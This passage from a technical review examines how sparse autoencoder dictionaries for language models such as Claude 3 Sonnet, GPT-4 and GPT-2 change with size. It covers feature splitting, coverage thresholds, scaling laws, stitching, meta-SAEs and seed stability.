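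The researchers drew their maps with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a standard method for plotting data with many dimensions. As Coenen and Pearce explain in *Understanding UMAP*, the method first links each point to its near neighbours, using a radius based on their distance, so it is smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones. It then arranges the points in two dimensions so that the links between them match the original links as well as possible.

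Because the radius varies, the map does not preserve density or long distances. Coenen and Pearce warn that cluster sizes mean nothing and that the distances between clusters may mean nothing either. Random noise can form apparent clusters, especially if UMAP uses only a few neighbours for each point. Different runs can also give different maps, although Coenen and Pearce found the results very similar. Pearce later joined Anthropic's project and made the maps for Claude 3 Sonnet.

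One failure they describe is that UMAP blends a tight cluster with a wide, sparse one around it, especially when the data have many dimensions. A family of San Francisco latents within a looser family of Californian ones could have this shape, so UMAP could hide the structure that a nested split would produce.

Biologists, who use UMAP to plot cells by the activity of many genes, have argued about how useful these pictures are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, showed that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data significantly, and considered the results counterproductive for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that the critics had measured the wrong thing. They agreed that the pictures do not preserve distances, but found that they can still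 preserve useful information about which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same class.

UMAP may be less reliable on language-model data. In a case study for *LayerFlow* (2025), a tool for exploring a language model's internal representations, an expert compared UMAP pictures with the original vectors. The pictures showed more distinct clusters than the vectors did, and many points appeared in a different cluster from their true nearest neighbours. Those vectors were representations of text, not decoder directions, so the errors in the Claude 3 Sonnet maps could be larger or smaller.

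These problems affect some of the findings about neighbourhoods more than others. The claim that Alcatraz is close to the bridge is about cosines, which a researcher can check without a map. The claim that there is a gradual transition from diseases to immune responses to organ systems depends more on the map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists "non-existent trajectories" among UMAP's known artefacts, along with exaggerated differences between clusters. The wide gap around the legal immunity latents may be exaggerated in this way. These latents may well form their own group, but the map is poor evidence of how far that group is from the rest.

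### What the chosen examples leave open

Templeton and colleagues intended these examples to illustrate the variety of latents, not to measure how often splitting occurs. They did not report what share of the 1M latents split or survived unchanged, or how many of the additional latents at 34M came from splitting and how many were novel. The San Francisco and earthquake cases show that both splitting and novel latents occur, but either could be far more common.

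The comparison also does not separate the effect of dictionary size from chance. The Claude 3 Sonnet results come from one dictionary of each size, whereas Bricken and colleagues had compared dictionaries for two separately trained one-layer models. A second 1M dictionary might have had two San Francisco latents, or none. Chance is less likely to explain the increase to eleven than the increase from one to two. All three dictionaries were also trained on the same layer, and splitting could look different near the beginning or end of the model, where other kinds of information matter more.

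Steering experiments provide some evidence that the narrow latents affect the model's output. When the bridge latent was held at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. But the paper does not compare this with the effect of adding broader directions together, such as those for San Francisco and for bridges, so the experiment cannot show that the model stores the bridge as a separate feature.

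"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports that getting an interesting result usually required setting a latent to a value outside its normal range. The paper suggests that this may be because only one latent was changed, when several with related meanings would normally fire together. If so, many latents also belong to families that fire together, and the neighbourhood maps do not show these families.

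The researchers warned about illusions from "messy feature splitting" when they discussed what the results mean for safety. An SAE might group fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty in one way when it could equally have grouped them in another, and some conclusions might depend on which grouping it learned. The researchers had seen no evidence of this but thought it possible. A direct test would be to train several dictionaries of the same size and compare how they divide the same concepts.

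The list of safety-relevant latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity* illustrates how this could matter. It includes one latent for biological weapons from the 1M dictionary and seven from the 34M dictionary, not counting one for smallpox. Some of the seven are narrow, such as one for terrorists' use of biological and chemical weapons and another for accidental releases or deliberate misuse. Others are described about as broadly as the 1M latent. Two have almost the same description, about engineering viruses to spread more easily or do more harm.

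Claude wrote most of these short descriptions, so latents with similar descriptions may still fire on different texts. The researchers also selected which latents to list, and did not present the list as an example of splitting. Even so, anyone using the 34M dictionary to detect discussion of biological weapons would have to check which texts each of the seven latents misses and whether the others cover them.

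## How coverage and error change with size in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Two measurements cover more than the hand-picked San Francisco and earthquake examples. Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had their own latents in each Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries for GPT-4 grow. Larger dictionaries did better on both measurements, but splitting, composition and novel latents could all contribute to the improvement.

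### The coverage test

To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for a particular concept, Templeton and colleagues followed four steps:

1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They kept the five latents that fired most strongly.
3. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five fires on.
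4. A person read the explanations and judged whether any of them gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

Some judgements were close, though most were clearer. For example, an explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while one with "especially Richard Feynman" instead would barely pass.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34M dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than the dictionary does. That is plausible, but the model could know about a borough without having a separate feature for it halfway through the model. It could represent the borough as a combination of other features, or retrieve its name in a later layer. Some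 of the boroughs without latents may therefore have no feature for the dictionary to find.

The test also doesn't detect splitting. A concept passes if one of the five latents matches it, even partially, so a city with one broad latent gets the same result as a city with eleven narrow ones. The test wouldn't detect absorption either, because a latent that fires on the prompt may not fire on other mentions of the concept.

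### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues then looked at what determines whether a concept has a latent. They used four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose both common and rare concepts, each with a one-word name that has few other common meanings. To estimate a concept's frequency, they searched text similar to the SAEs' training data for its name with a space on either side. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead.

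Elements mentioned frequently in the text almost always had latents, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The table lists this fraction for each dictionary, not the measured threshold, which is slightly lower.

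| Dictionary | Alive latents (millions) | One over that number | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 970 |
| 4M | 2.73 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 370 |
| 34M | 11.7 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 85 |

A concept with 200 mentions per billion tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the 34M dictionary but not in the other two. The chance of having a latent rises gradually with a concept's frequency. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents put the results for all three dictionaries roughly on one S-shaped curve.

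By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, 85 times as many as the 34M dictionary has. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in that dictionary, the total size would be nearly 3 billion. Researchers would also almost always count a latent for such a concept as dead, because if it fired only when the concept occurred, it would have about a 1% chance of firing in the usual sample of 10 million tokens.

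Rare concepts also require more training data. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE must see each concept a fixed number of times, the number of training tokens should grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so 85 times as many latents would require about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found slower growth for GPT-4, with the tokens needed for convergence increasing roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, a dictionary 16 times larger would need only about six times as many tokens. They expect this trend to break eventually, because each latent would have ever fewer examples to learn from.

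It is unclear whether the dictionary lacks latents for some elements because of the model's training data or the SAE's. Claude 3 Sonnet and its SAEs learned from similar mixtures of text, so a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other. The model may have no feature for a rare element, or it may have one that was active too rarely in the SAE's training data for the SAE to learn it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs for rare concepts in a particular domain, which could help to separate these explanations. If a modestly sized dictionary trained on chemistry texts had latents for elements that the 34M dictionary lacks, the model must represent those elements.

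### Why frequency sets the threshold

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts with a simplified model that explains why an SAE would favour common concepts. In this model, every feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and one latent can reconstruct it perfectly. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, but only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. A latent for a feature that occurs on a fraction *p* of tokens therefore reduces the average loss by *p*(1 − λ), so an SAE with *N* latents does best by giving one to each of the *N* most common features.

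Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the spacing of the thresholds may come from Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most frequent item in a collection is about 1/*n* as frequent as the top item. If the top concept has frequency *c*, the rarest concept that *N* latents can cover has frequency *c*/*N*, so a dictionary with ten times as many alive latents reaches concepts ten times rarer. Zipf's law explains this scaling better than the exact threshold, because *c*/*N* is just below 1/*N* only if the most common concept occurs on nearly every token.

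In this simplified model, every added latent represents a new feature, so none split old ones. The San Francisco split fits only if the narrower latents count as separate features, each rarer than the city as a whole. But the combinations that Till described would also appear in order of frequency, so we can't use the frequency rule to tell whether the narrow latents match features of the language model.

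Feature manifolds could break the pattern, because an SAE may keep reducing its loss by covering a common manifold more finely instead of learning rarer features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE learned only 3 million features. They left open whether real SAEs behave this way. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the threshold kept pace with the number of alive latents over an 11-fold range, which suggests that manifolds were not taking up a rapidly growing share of the latents at those sizes.

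### Concepts without a latent of their own

Several latents together may cover a concept that has no latent of its own, as with earthquakes in the 1M dictionary. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Information about a London borough that lacks its own latent could be spread across latents in this way, or it could be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The coverage test does not distinguish between these possibilities.

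A larger dictionary can therefore gain coverage without adding any information. If it adds a latent for New York City, it may have found a feature that the smaller one missed, but composition could also have produced that latent from two that together already identified the city. The same applies to rare concepts with one-word names, since a chemical element is also a combination of properties. The borough and element results show that larger dictionaries have more specific latents, but not how many of those latents add information.

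### The GPT-4 dictionary

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model rather than halfway, as for Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 7% of the latents were dead, leaving about 15 million alive, more than in the 34M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They kept latents alive mainly by starting each one with matching encoder and decoder directions and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of the latents died in their tests.

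Gao and colleagues tested how much the reconstruction preserves by substituting it for the original activations and running the rest of GPT-4 on it. The resulting language-modelling loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On a more common scale, where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros and 100% means leaving them intact, the same dictionary scores 98.2%. The researchers considered that scale misleading because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

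They also compared dictionaries of different sizes on several measures of quality, mostly using GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model:

- **Prediction.** How little the model's predictions suffer when it uses the reconstruction.
- **Known concepts.** How well the best single latent answers each of 61 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is in French.
- **Simple explanations.** How accurately a short pattern of tokens predicts when a latent fires.
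- **Narrow effects.** How few of the model's possible next tokens are affected when a latent is turned off.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. For GPT-4 itself, the score on known concepts improved during training and beat a baseline that used single coordinates of the residual stream, but many GPT-4 latents fired on unrelated text.

The score on known concepts is biased towards large dictionaries, because more latents mean more chances of a lucky match. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues found this bias in SAEs for image models and corrected for it by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026). Luck cannot explain all of the GPT-4 result, since the score rose during training while the number of latents stayed the same. The coverage test for Claude 3 Sonnet is less vulnerable to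 this bias, because it uses only five latents whatever the dictionary's size.

Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is striped, and checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off accordingly. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to the change, and medium-sized ones offered the best balance.

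Splitting should lower the score on known concepts. If a latent for French text split into four for equally common kinds of French text, the best of them would fire on only a quarter of the cases. The score improved overall, which hints that larger dictionaries often kept, or gained, latents about as broad as the concepts tested. But this evidence is weak because the score uses each latent's value before the TopK step sets the weaker ones to zero, so a latent could help identify French text without firing on it.

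### The scaling law and its floor

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, where *n* is the number of latents and *k* is the number active on each token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

An error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and does so faster when more latents are active. The other term does not depend on *n*, so it acts as a floor. With 32 active latents, the formula becomes:

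$$L(n,32) \approx 1.494\,n^{-0.1626} + 0.199$$

| Number of latents | Shrinking term | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2²⁰) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 16 million (2²⁴) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| 1 trillion | 0.017 | 0.199 | 0.216 |

The values for a billion and a trillion latents are extrapolations far beyond the data. The formula also applies to dictionaries trained until the error stops improving, and the researchers lacked the compute to do this for the 16-million-latent dictionary. So 0.299 is the predicted error for a fully trained dictionary of that size, not the error of the actual one.

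Halving the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows takes about 71 times as many latents. Larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features, although continued improvement with size does not show that there is a definite total.

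Gao and colleagues included the floor because the formula fitted much better with it, but it surprised them because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. They tentatively suggest that parts of the activations have little structure, or are even pure noise, and that error from these parts falls extremely slowly as the dictionary grows. When they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional data, the error fell as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. At those rates, halving the error takes 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small but more than 30 million times as many for the noise, so the error from noise would look constant over any practical range of sizes.

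The researchers imagine an infinitely wide dictionary with only one active latent per token. Its latents would point in every possible direction, so one would always match the activation exactly and the error would be zero, but the dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The fitted formula, however, gives an error floor of 0.27 for *k* = 1, so the floor applies only to dictionaries of the sizes that researchers can train. Even reducing the error to 0.1 with one active latent would take roughly 10³⁸⁴ latents if activations were spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions.

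A dictionary growing towards that limit would keep splitting its latents, replacing them with narrower ones in nearby directions. Its error would fall at every step, even if none of the new latents matched a feature of the model. Even a modest increase in size makes reconstruction easier, because choosing 32 latents from 16 million can convey 128 more bits per token than choosing 32 from 1 million. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that comparing errors across sizes is not entirely fair.

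The rate of improvement does not show what causes it either. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, error follows a power law both when an SAE keeps finding rarer features and when it mostly covers common manifolds more finely. An exponent of about −0.16 could arise in either case.

### No tracing of latents between sizes

Gao and colleagues did not trace how the latents in one dictionary relate to those in a larger one, so their GPT-4 results do not test splitting directly. The closest they came was to compare the most frequently active latents in various GPT-2 small dictionaries, including some of different sizes, and the same few kept appearing. One fires more and more towards the end of a passage, another more towards the beginning, and a third responds to repetitive text. These latents evidently persisted as the dictionaries grew, but they are active on 20% to 40% of tokens and are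 unlikely to be typical.

The researchers also found that the typical latent fires more rarely in a larger dictionary, largely because the number of active latents is fixed. With 32 active on each token, the average latent fires once every 32,768 tokens in a dictionary of 2²⁰ latents and once every 524,288 in a dictionary of 2²⁴. These averages are the same whether the additional latents divide old subjects, combine them or cover new ones, so the lower firing rate is little evidence of splitting.

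## Comparing small and large dictionaries latent by latent

The coverage test and the scaling law both treat a dictionary as a whole. Leask and colleagues studied individual latents to test whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no member has smaller parts). They moved latents from large dictionaries into small ones and tried to break the latents of a large dictionary down into simpler parts.

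### Moving latents between dictionaries

The method for moving latents, called SAE stitching, relies on the fact that an SAE's reconstruction is a sum. In a ReLU SAE, each latent has its own encoder weights and threshold, so it fires on the same tokens in whichever dictionary it is placed. Researchers can therefore build a hybrid from any set *S* of latents in a small dictionary and any set *L* in a large one:

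$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \in L} g_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{h}_j$$

Here *g*ⱼ and **h**ⱼ are the firing strengths and decoder directions of the large dictionary's latents. The offset **b** is a weighted average of the two dictionaries' offsets, which were almost identical in the SAEs tested.

A transplanted latent helps only if the small dictionary has missed what it adds. Suppose the small dictionary leaves an error vector **r**, and the new latent fires with strength *g* along a direction **h** of length 1. The squared error becomes:

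$$\|\mathbf{r} - g\mathbf{h}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - 2g\,(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{h}) + g^2$$

Adding the latent lowers the reconstruction error only if **r** · **h** is greater than *g*/2, so the small dictionary must have missed more than half of the new latent's contribution. Otherwise the hybrid counts too much of the same information twice.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used decoder directions as a guide:

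1. **Match.** For each latent in the large dictionary, find its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the small one.
2. **Sort.** If this cosine is below a threshold, call the latent *novel*. Otherwise, call it a *reconstruction latent*, because it largely reconstructs what the small dictionary already covers.
3. **Add.** Insert the novel latents into the small dictionary one at a time, measuring the error and L0 (the average number of active latents) along the way.
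4. **Group.** Link a small-dictionary latent to a large-dictionary latent wherever their cosine exceeds the threshold. Each connected group is a feature family.
5. **Swap.** Go through the families, replacing the small dictionary's members with the large dictionary's, and keep measuring.

The hybrid gradually turns into the larger dictionary. The threshold for GPT-2 small was 0.7, roughly where the added latents changed from lowering the error to raising it. Bussmann and Leask called this choice somewhat arbitrary in an earlier post about the method, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, but the formula above gives a reason for it. If the closest latent in the small dictionary has a cosine of *c* with the new latent, it can supply at most a share *c*² of the new latent's contribution. If nothing else in the small dictionary helps, the new latent lowers the error when *c*² is below a half,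 or *c* is below about 0.71.

For Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the threshold was only 0.4. A latent in the small dictionary that has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a new latent can supply just a quarter of the new latent's contribution, yet adding new latents with matches this close tended to raise the error. Several latents in the small dictionary were probably supplying the rest together. Several latents in the 1M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet could be covering earthquakes in the same way.

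### The share of novel latents

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. They also used two existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary, with cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.35, fire on verbs such as "suggest" and "note", on words such as "surely", and on protection and security. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than usual, and the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. By contrast, both dictionaries have a latent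 for the word "with", and the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary separately and recorded what happened to the error:

| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

The cosine rule therefore predicted the direction of the change for 80% of the latents. It was much more reliable for the novel latents, since almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. The L1 penalty may partly explain why those reconstruction latents helped. It makes an SAE reconstruct features at less than full strength, so counting some information twice can bring the total closer to the right value.

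Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two dictionaries. Splitting seems to have accounted for little of the growth at this step. The 768 original latents had 879 counterparts in the larger dictionary, only 111 more than a one-for-one match would give, while 657 latents were novel. Splitting could have played a larger part if many of the original latents disappeared.

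For larger sizes, the post gives a general figure of about 35% novel latents but doesn't name the pair of dictionaries compared. In a more informative experiment, Bussmann and Leask started a pool with the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary and went through the next six sizes in order, adding each latent whose cosine similarity with everything already in the pool was below 0.7. The table gives the share added at each stage, calculated from the pool sizes they reported. This calculation assumes that the pool of 10,485 latents they compared with the 12,288-latent dictionary includes every size up to that one.

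| Dictionaries | Total latents | Added to the pool | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | about 29,700 | 40% |

The share of novel latents barely changed over a 32-fold increase in dictionary size, though it should fall if the dictionaries were approaching a complete set of features. These are not exactly the shares for neighbouring pairs of dictionaries, because a latent might match one in the previous dictionary that was not in the pool.

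With a retrained decoder, the pool of about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But pooled dictionaries also have far more latents active at once (an average of 110 for the pool of 10,485, compared with 44 for the dictionary of 12,288), so the lower error does not show that they are better.

### Splits that a cosine threshold misses

Some latents classed as novel could still come from a split. In the comments on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, one of the researchers described a weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 that had split into latents for individual days in the dictionary of 49,152. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the day latents' directions. If seven day latents have a pairwise cosine of 0.3, their average has a cosine of 0.63 with each, so a threshold of 0.7 would class all seven as novel, even though together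 they replace the weekday latent. With a pairwise cosine of 0.5, the average would have a cosine of 0.76 with each, and the method would detect the split.

Composition causes a similar problem. An equal mixture of two orthogonal directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold, but for an equal mixture of three the figure is only 0.58. A latent for "question in French" might therefore count as a reconstruction latent, while one for "polite question in French" would count as novel.

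Some latents in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries closely matched more than one latent in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues interpreted this as composition, or at least blending, of the smaller dictionary's latents. They did not report how many latents did this. Their graph probably undercounts them, because a latent can pass the similarity threshold with two unrelated latents only if it mixes them almost equally.

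Swapping families almost always reduced L0, which means the larger dictionary used fewer active latents to describe similar information. The effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues write both that the swaps lowered it on average and that they generally raised it, and the earlier post reports that most individual swaps raised it. These statements are compatible if a minority of swaps lowered the error by a lot, or if swaps work better after the novel latents are in place. The consistent gain in sparsity is what one would expect if the sparsity objective causes much of the splitting.

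### Breaking latents down into meta-latents

Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* to look for latents that combine several simpler ones. A meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a language model's activations. Theirs had 2,304 *meta-latents* and learned to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. About four meta-latents were active for each direction, so the average meta-latent contributed to about 85 latents.

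A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E.

Other latents have similarly varied parts. A rugby latent includes meta-latents for sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with "R", and a latent for the Android operating system includes meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These lists mix meaning, spelling and loose association, so they don't define the concepts the latents represent.

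The researchers tested the decompositions by having GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents these matched best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. It would be harder if the model had to tell Einstein from other famous physicists.

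Many of the meta-latents had directions close to those of latents in the dictionary of 3,072, trained on activations in the usual way. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is evidence for Till's prediction that a narrow latent's direction is roughly the sum of the directions of a few broader latents.

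How rough the sum is matters, though, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is far more than chance would produce. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. But the remaining 45% could mean several things:

- **A feature specific to the latent.** The model might have its own feature for Einstein. The SAE could still have folded "German" and "scientist" into the latent's direction, as in absorption. The latent would then be partly a composition and partly a feature of the model.
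- **More components.** A meta-SAE with more meta-latents, or more of them active at once, might account for the rest. This would be weak evidence of composition, because a meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could simply copy every latent.
- **Accidents of training.** Part of each direction may depend on the SAE's random starting weights.

To distinguish the first explanation from the others, one could add only the unexplained part of the Einstein direction to GPT-2's activations and check whether the model becomes more likely to mention Einstein.

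Given the meta-SAE results, the 40% share of novel latents probably overstates how much of a larger dictionary is new, because stitching can class a latent as novel even when it consists largely of directions the small dictionary already contains. If four orthogonal meta-latents contribute equally to a latent and together explain 55% of its direction, each has a cosine of about 0.37 with it. If a small dictionary contained those four directions, stitching would still class the latent as novel, because 0.37 is below even Gemma's threshold of 0.4.

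### Comparisons in larger open dictionaries

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) compared somewhat larger dictionaries for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They trained TopK dictionaries with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents at every layer. For a case study, they chose a latent from the smaller dictionary at a middle layer. This latent fires on historical events that harmed humanity. They collected its closest neighbours in three dictionaries, including a version of the smaller one trained with an L1 penalty, for a total of 36 latents.

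All 36 latents concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events, and the lowest cosine between any two of them was 0.28. For comparison, the researchers drew as many random directions as each dictionary has latents, in the same 4,096 dimensions, and the highest cosine between any two was about 0.1. Chance therefore doesn't explain why these latents cluster together.

The larger dictionary had a latent that fired only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller ones was for historical movements in general. He and colleagues concluded that larger dictionaries learn entirely new features, not only combinations of old ones. The example does not establish this, because Brexit is a historical movement and the latent could have come from a split. A combination of latents for Britain, the European Union and referendums might also have a similar direction. A better test would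 be to train a meta-SAE or try to rebuild the Brexit direction from several latents in the smaller dictionary.

Stitching could also work with much larger dictionaries. Gemma Scope, the open collection from which Leask and colleagues took their Gemma dictionaries, includes some with about a million latents, roughly the size of the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The dictionaries they compared were at least 30 times smaller. However, the Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, so its dictionaries may resemble each other more than independently trained ones would.

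### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Some differences between small and large dictionaries could come from the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different seeds and found that 94% of latents in one had a match above 0.7 in another. A different seed alone would therefore make about 6% of latents look novel at that size, far fewer than the 43% they found when doubling the dictionary from 768 latents.

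Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in TopK dictionaries. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents, even though they were trained on the same text in the same order. Dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

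In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents were *stable*, appearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 10% were *unstable*, appearing in at most 5%.

| Study | Model | Dictionary size | SAE type | Average match with another seed |
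|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | L1 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | TopK | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | TopK | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | TopK | 30% |

These figures do not form a simple trend with size, because the models, SAE types and criteria also differ. Paulo and Belrose varied one factor at a time and found that agreement fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active, and rose with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of latents were unstable in a dictionary trained with an L1 penalty, compared with 10% for TopK at a similar L0, although the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

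The amount of training data also affects how well latents match between dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good. This could affect the stitching results, because Leask and colleagues trained every GPT-2 dictionary on the same 300 million tokens. A latent in the largest dictionary fired about a hundred times less often during training than one in the smallest, so some latents in the larger dictionaries may look novel because they were still changing when training ended.

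Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a match in a dictionary trained from another seed were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Gerasimov and colleagues, however, found that removing unstable latents did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Unstable latents were also more likely to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro".

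The unstable latents from different seeds had different directions but occupied much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 features, 80 had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but they divided up the plane differently each time, and latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Some seed differences in real models may likewise come from dividing the same region in different ways, in which case a family of latents could be reproducible even when its individual latents are not.

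This makes comparisons between TopK dictionaries of different sizes harder to interpret. If two dictionaries of the same size share only 30% to 42% of their latents, a larger one would appear to have many novel latents even if size made no difference. The Brexit latent, for example, might have appeared in a second dictionary of 32,000 latents. The L1 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are of the more stable type, but they are hundreds of times larger than those in which Leask and colleagues measured 94% agreement.

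Matching directions may not be enough to show that two latents do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, recommends also testing whether an edit to one latent has the same effect on the model's output as the same edit to its match. A larger share of pairs passed this test in a later layer than in an earlier one.

### Whether any size gives canonical units

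Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a unique, complete and atomic set of units. Their evidence is strongest against completeness. Small dictionaries lack information that larger ones have, since 628 of the 657 novel latents improved the reconstruction. The steady share of novel latents suggests that even the dictionary of 49,152 latents was not close to complete, though this does not rule out a complete dictionary at some much larger size. The novel latents are also some evidence against Bricken and colleagues' expectation that small dictionaries would work as summaries.

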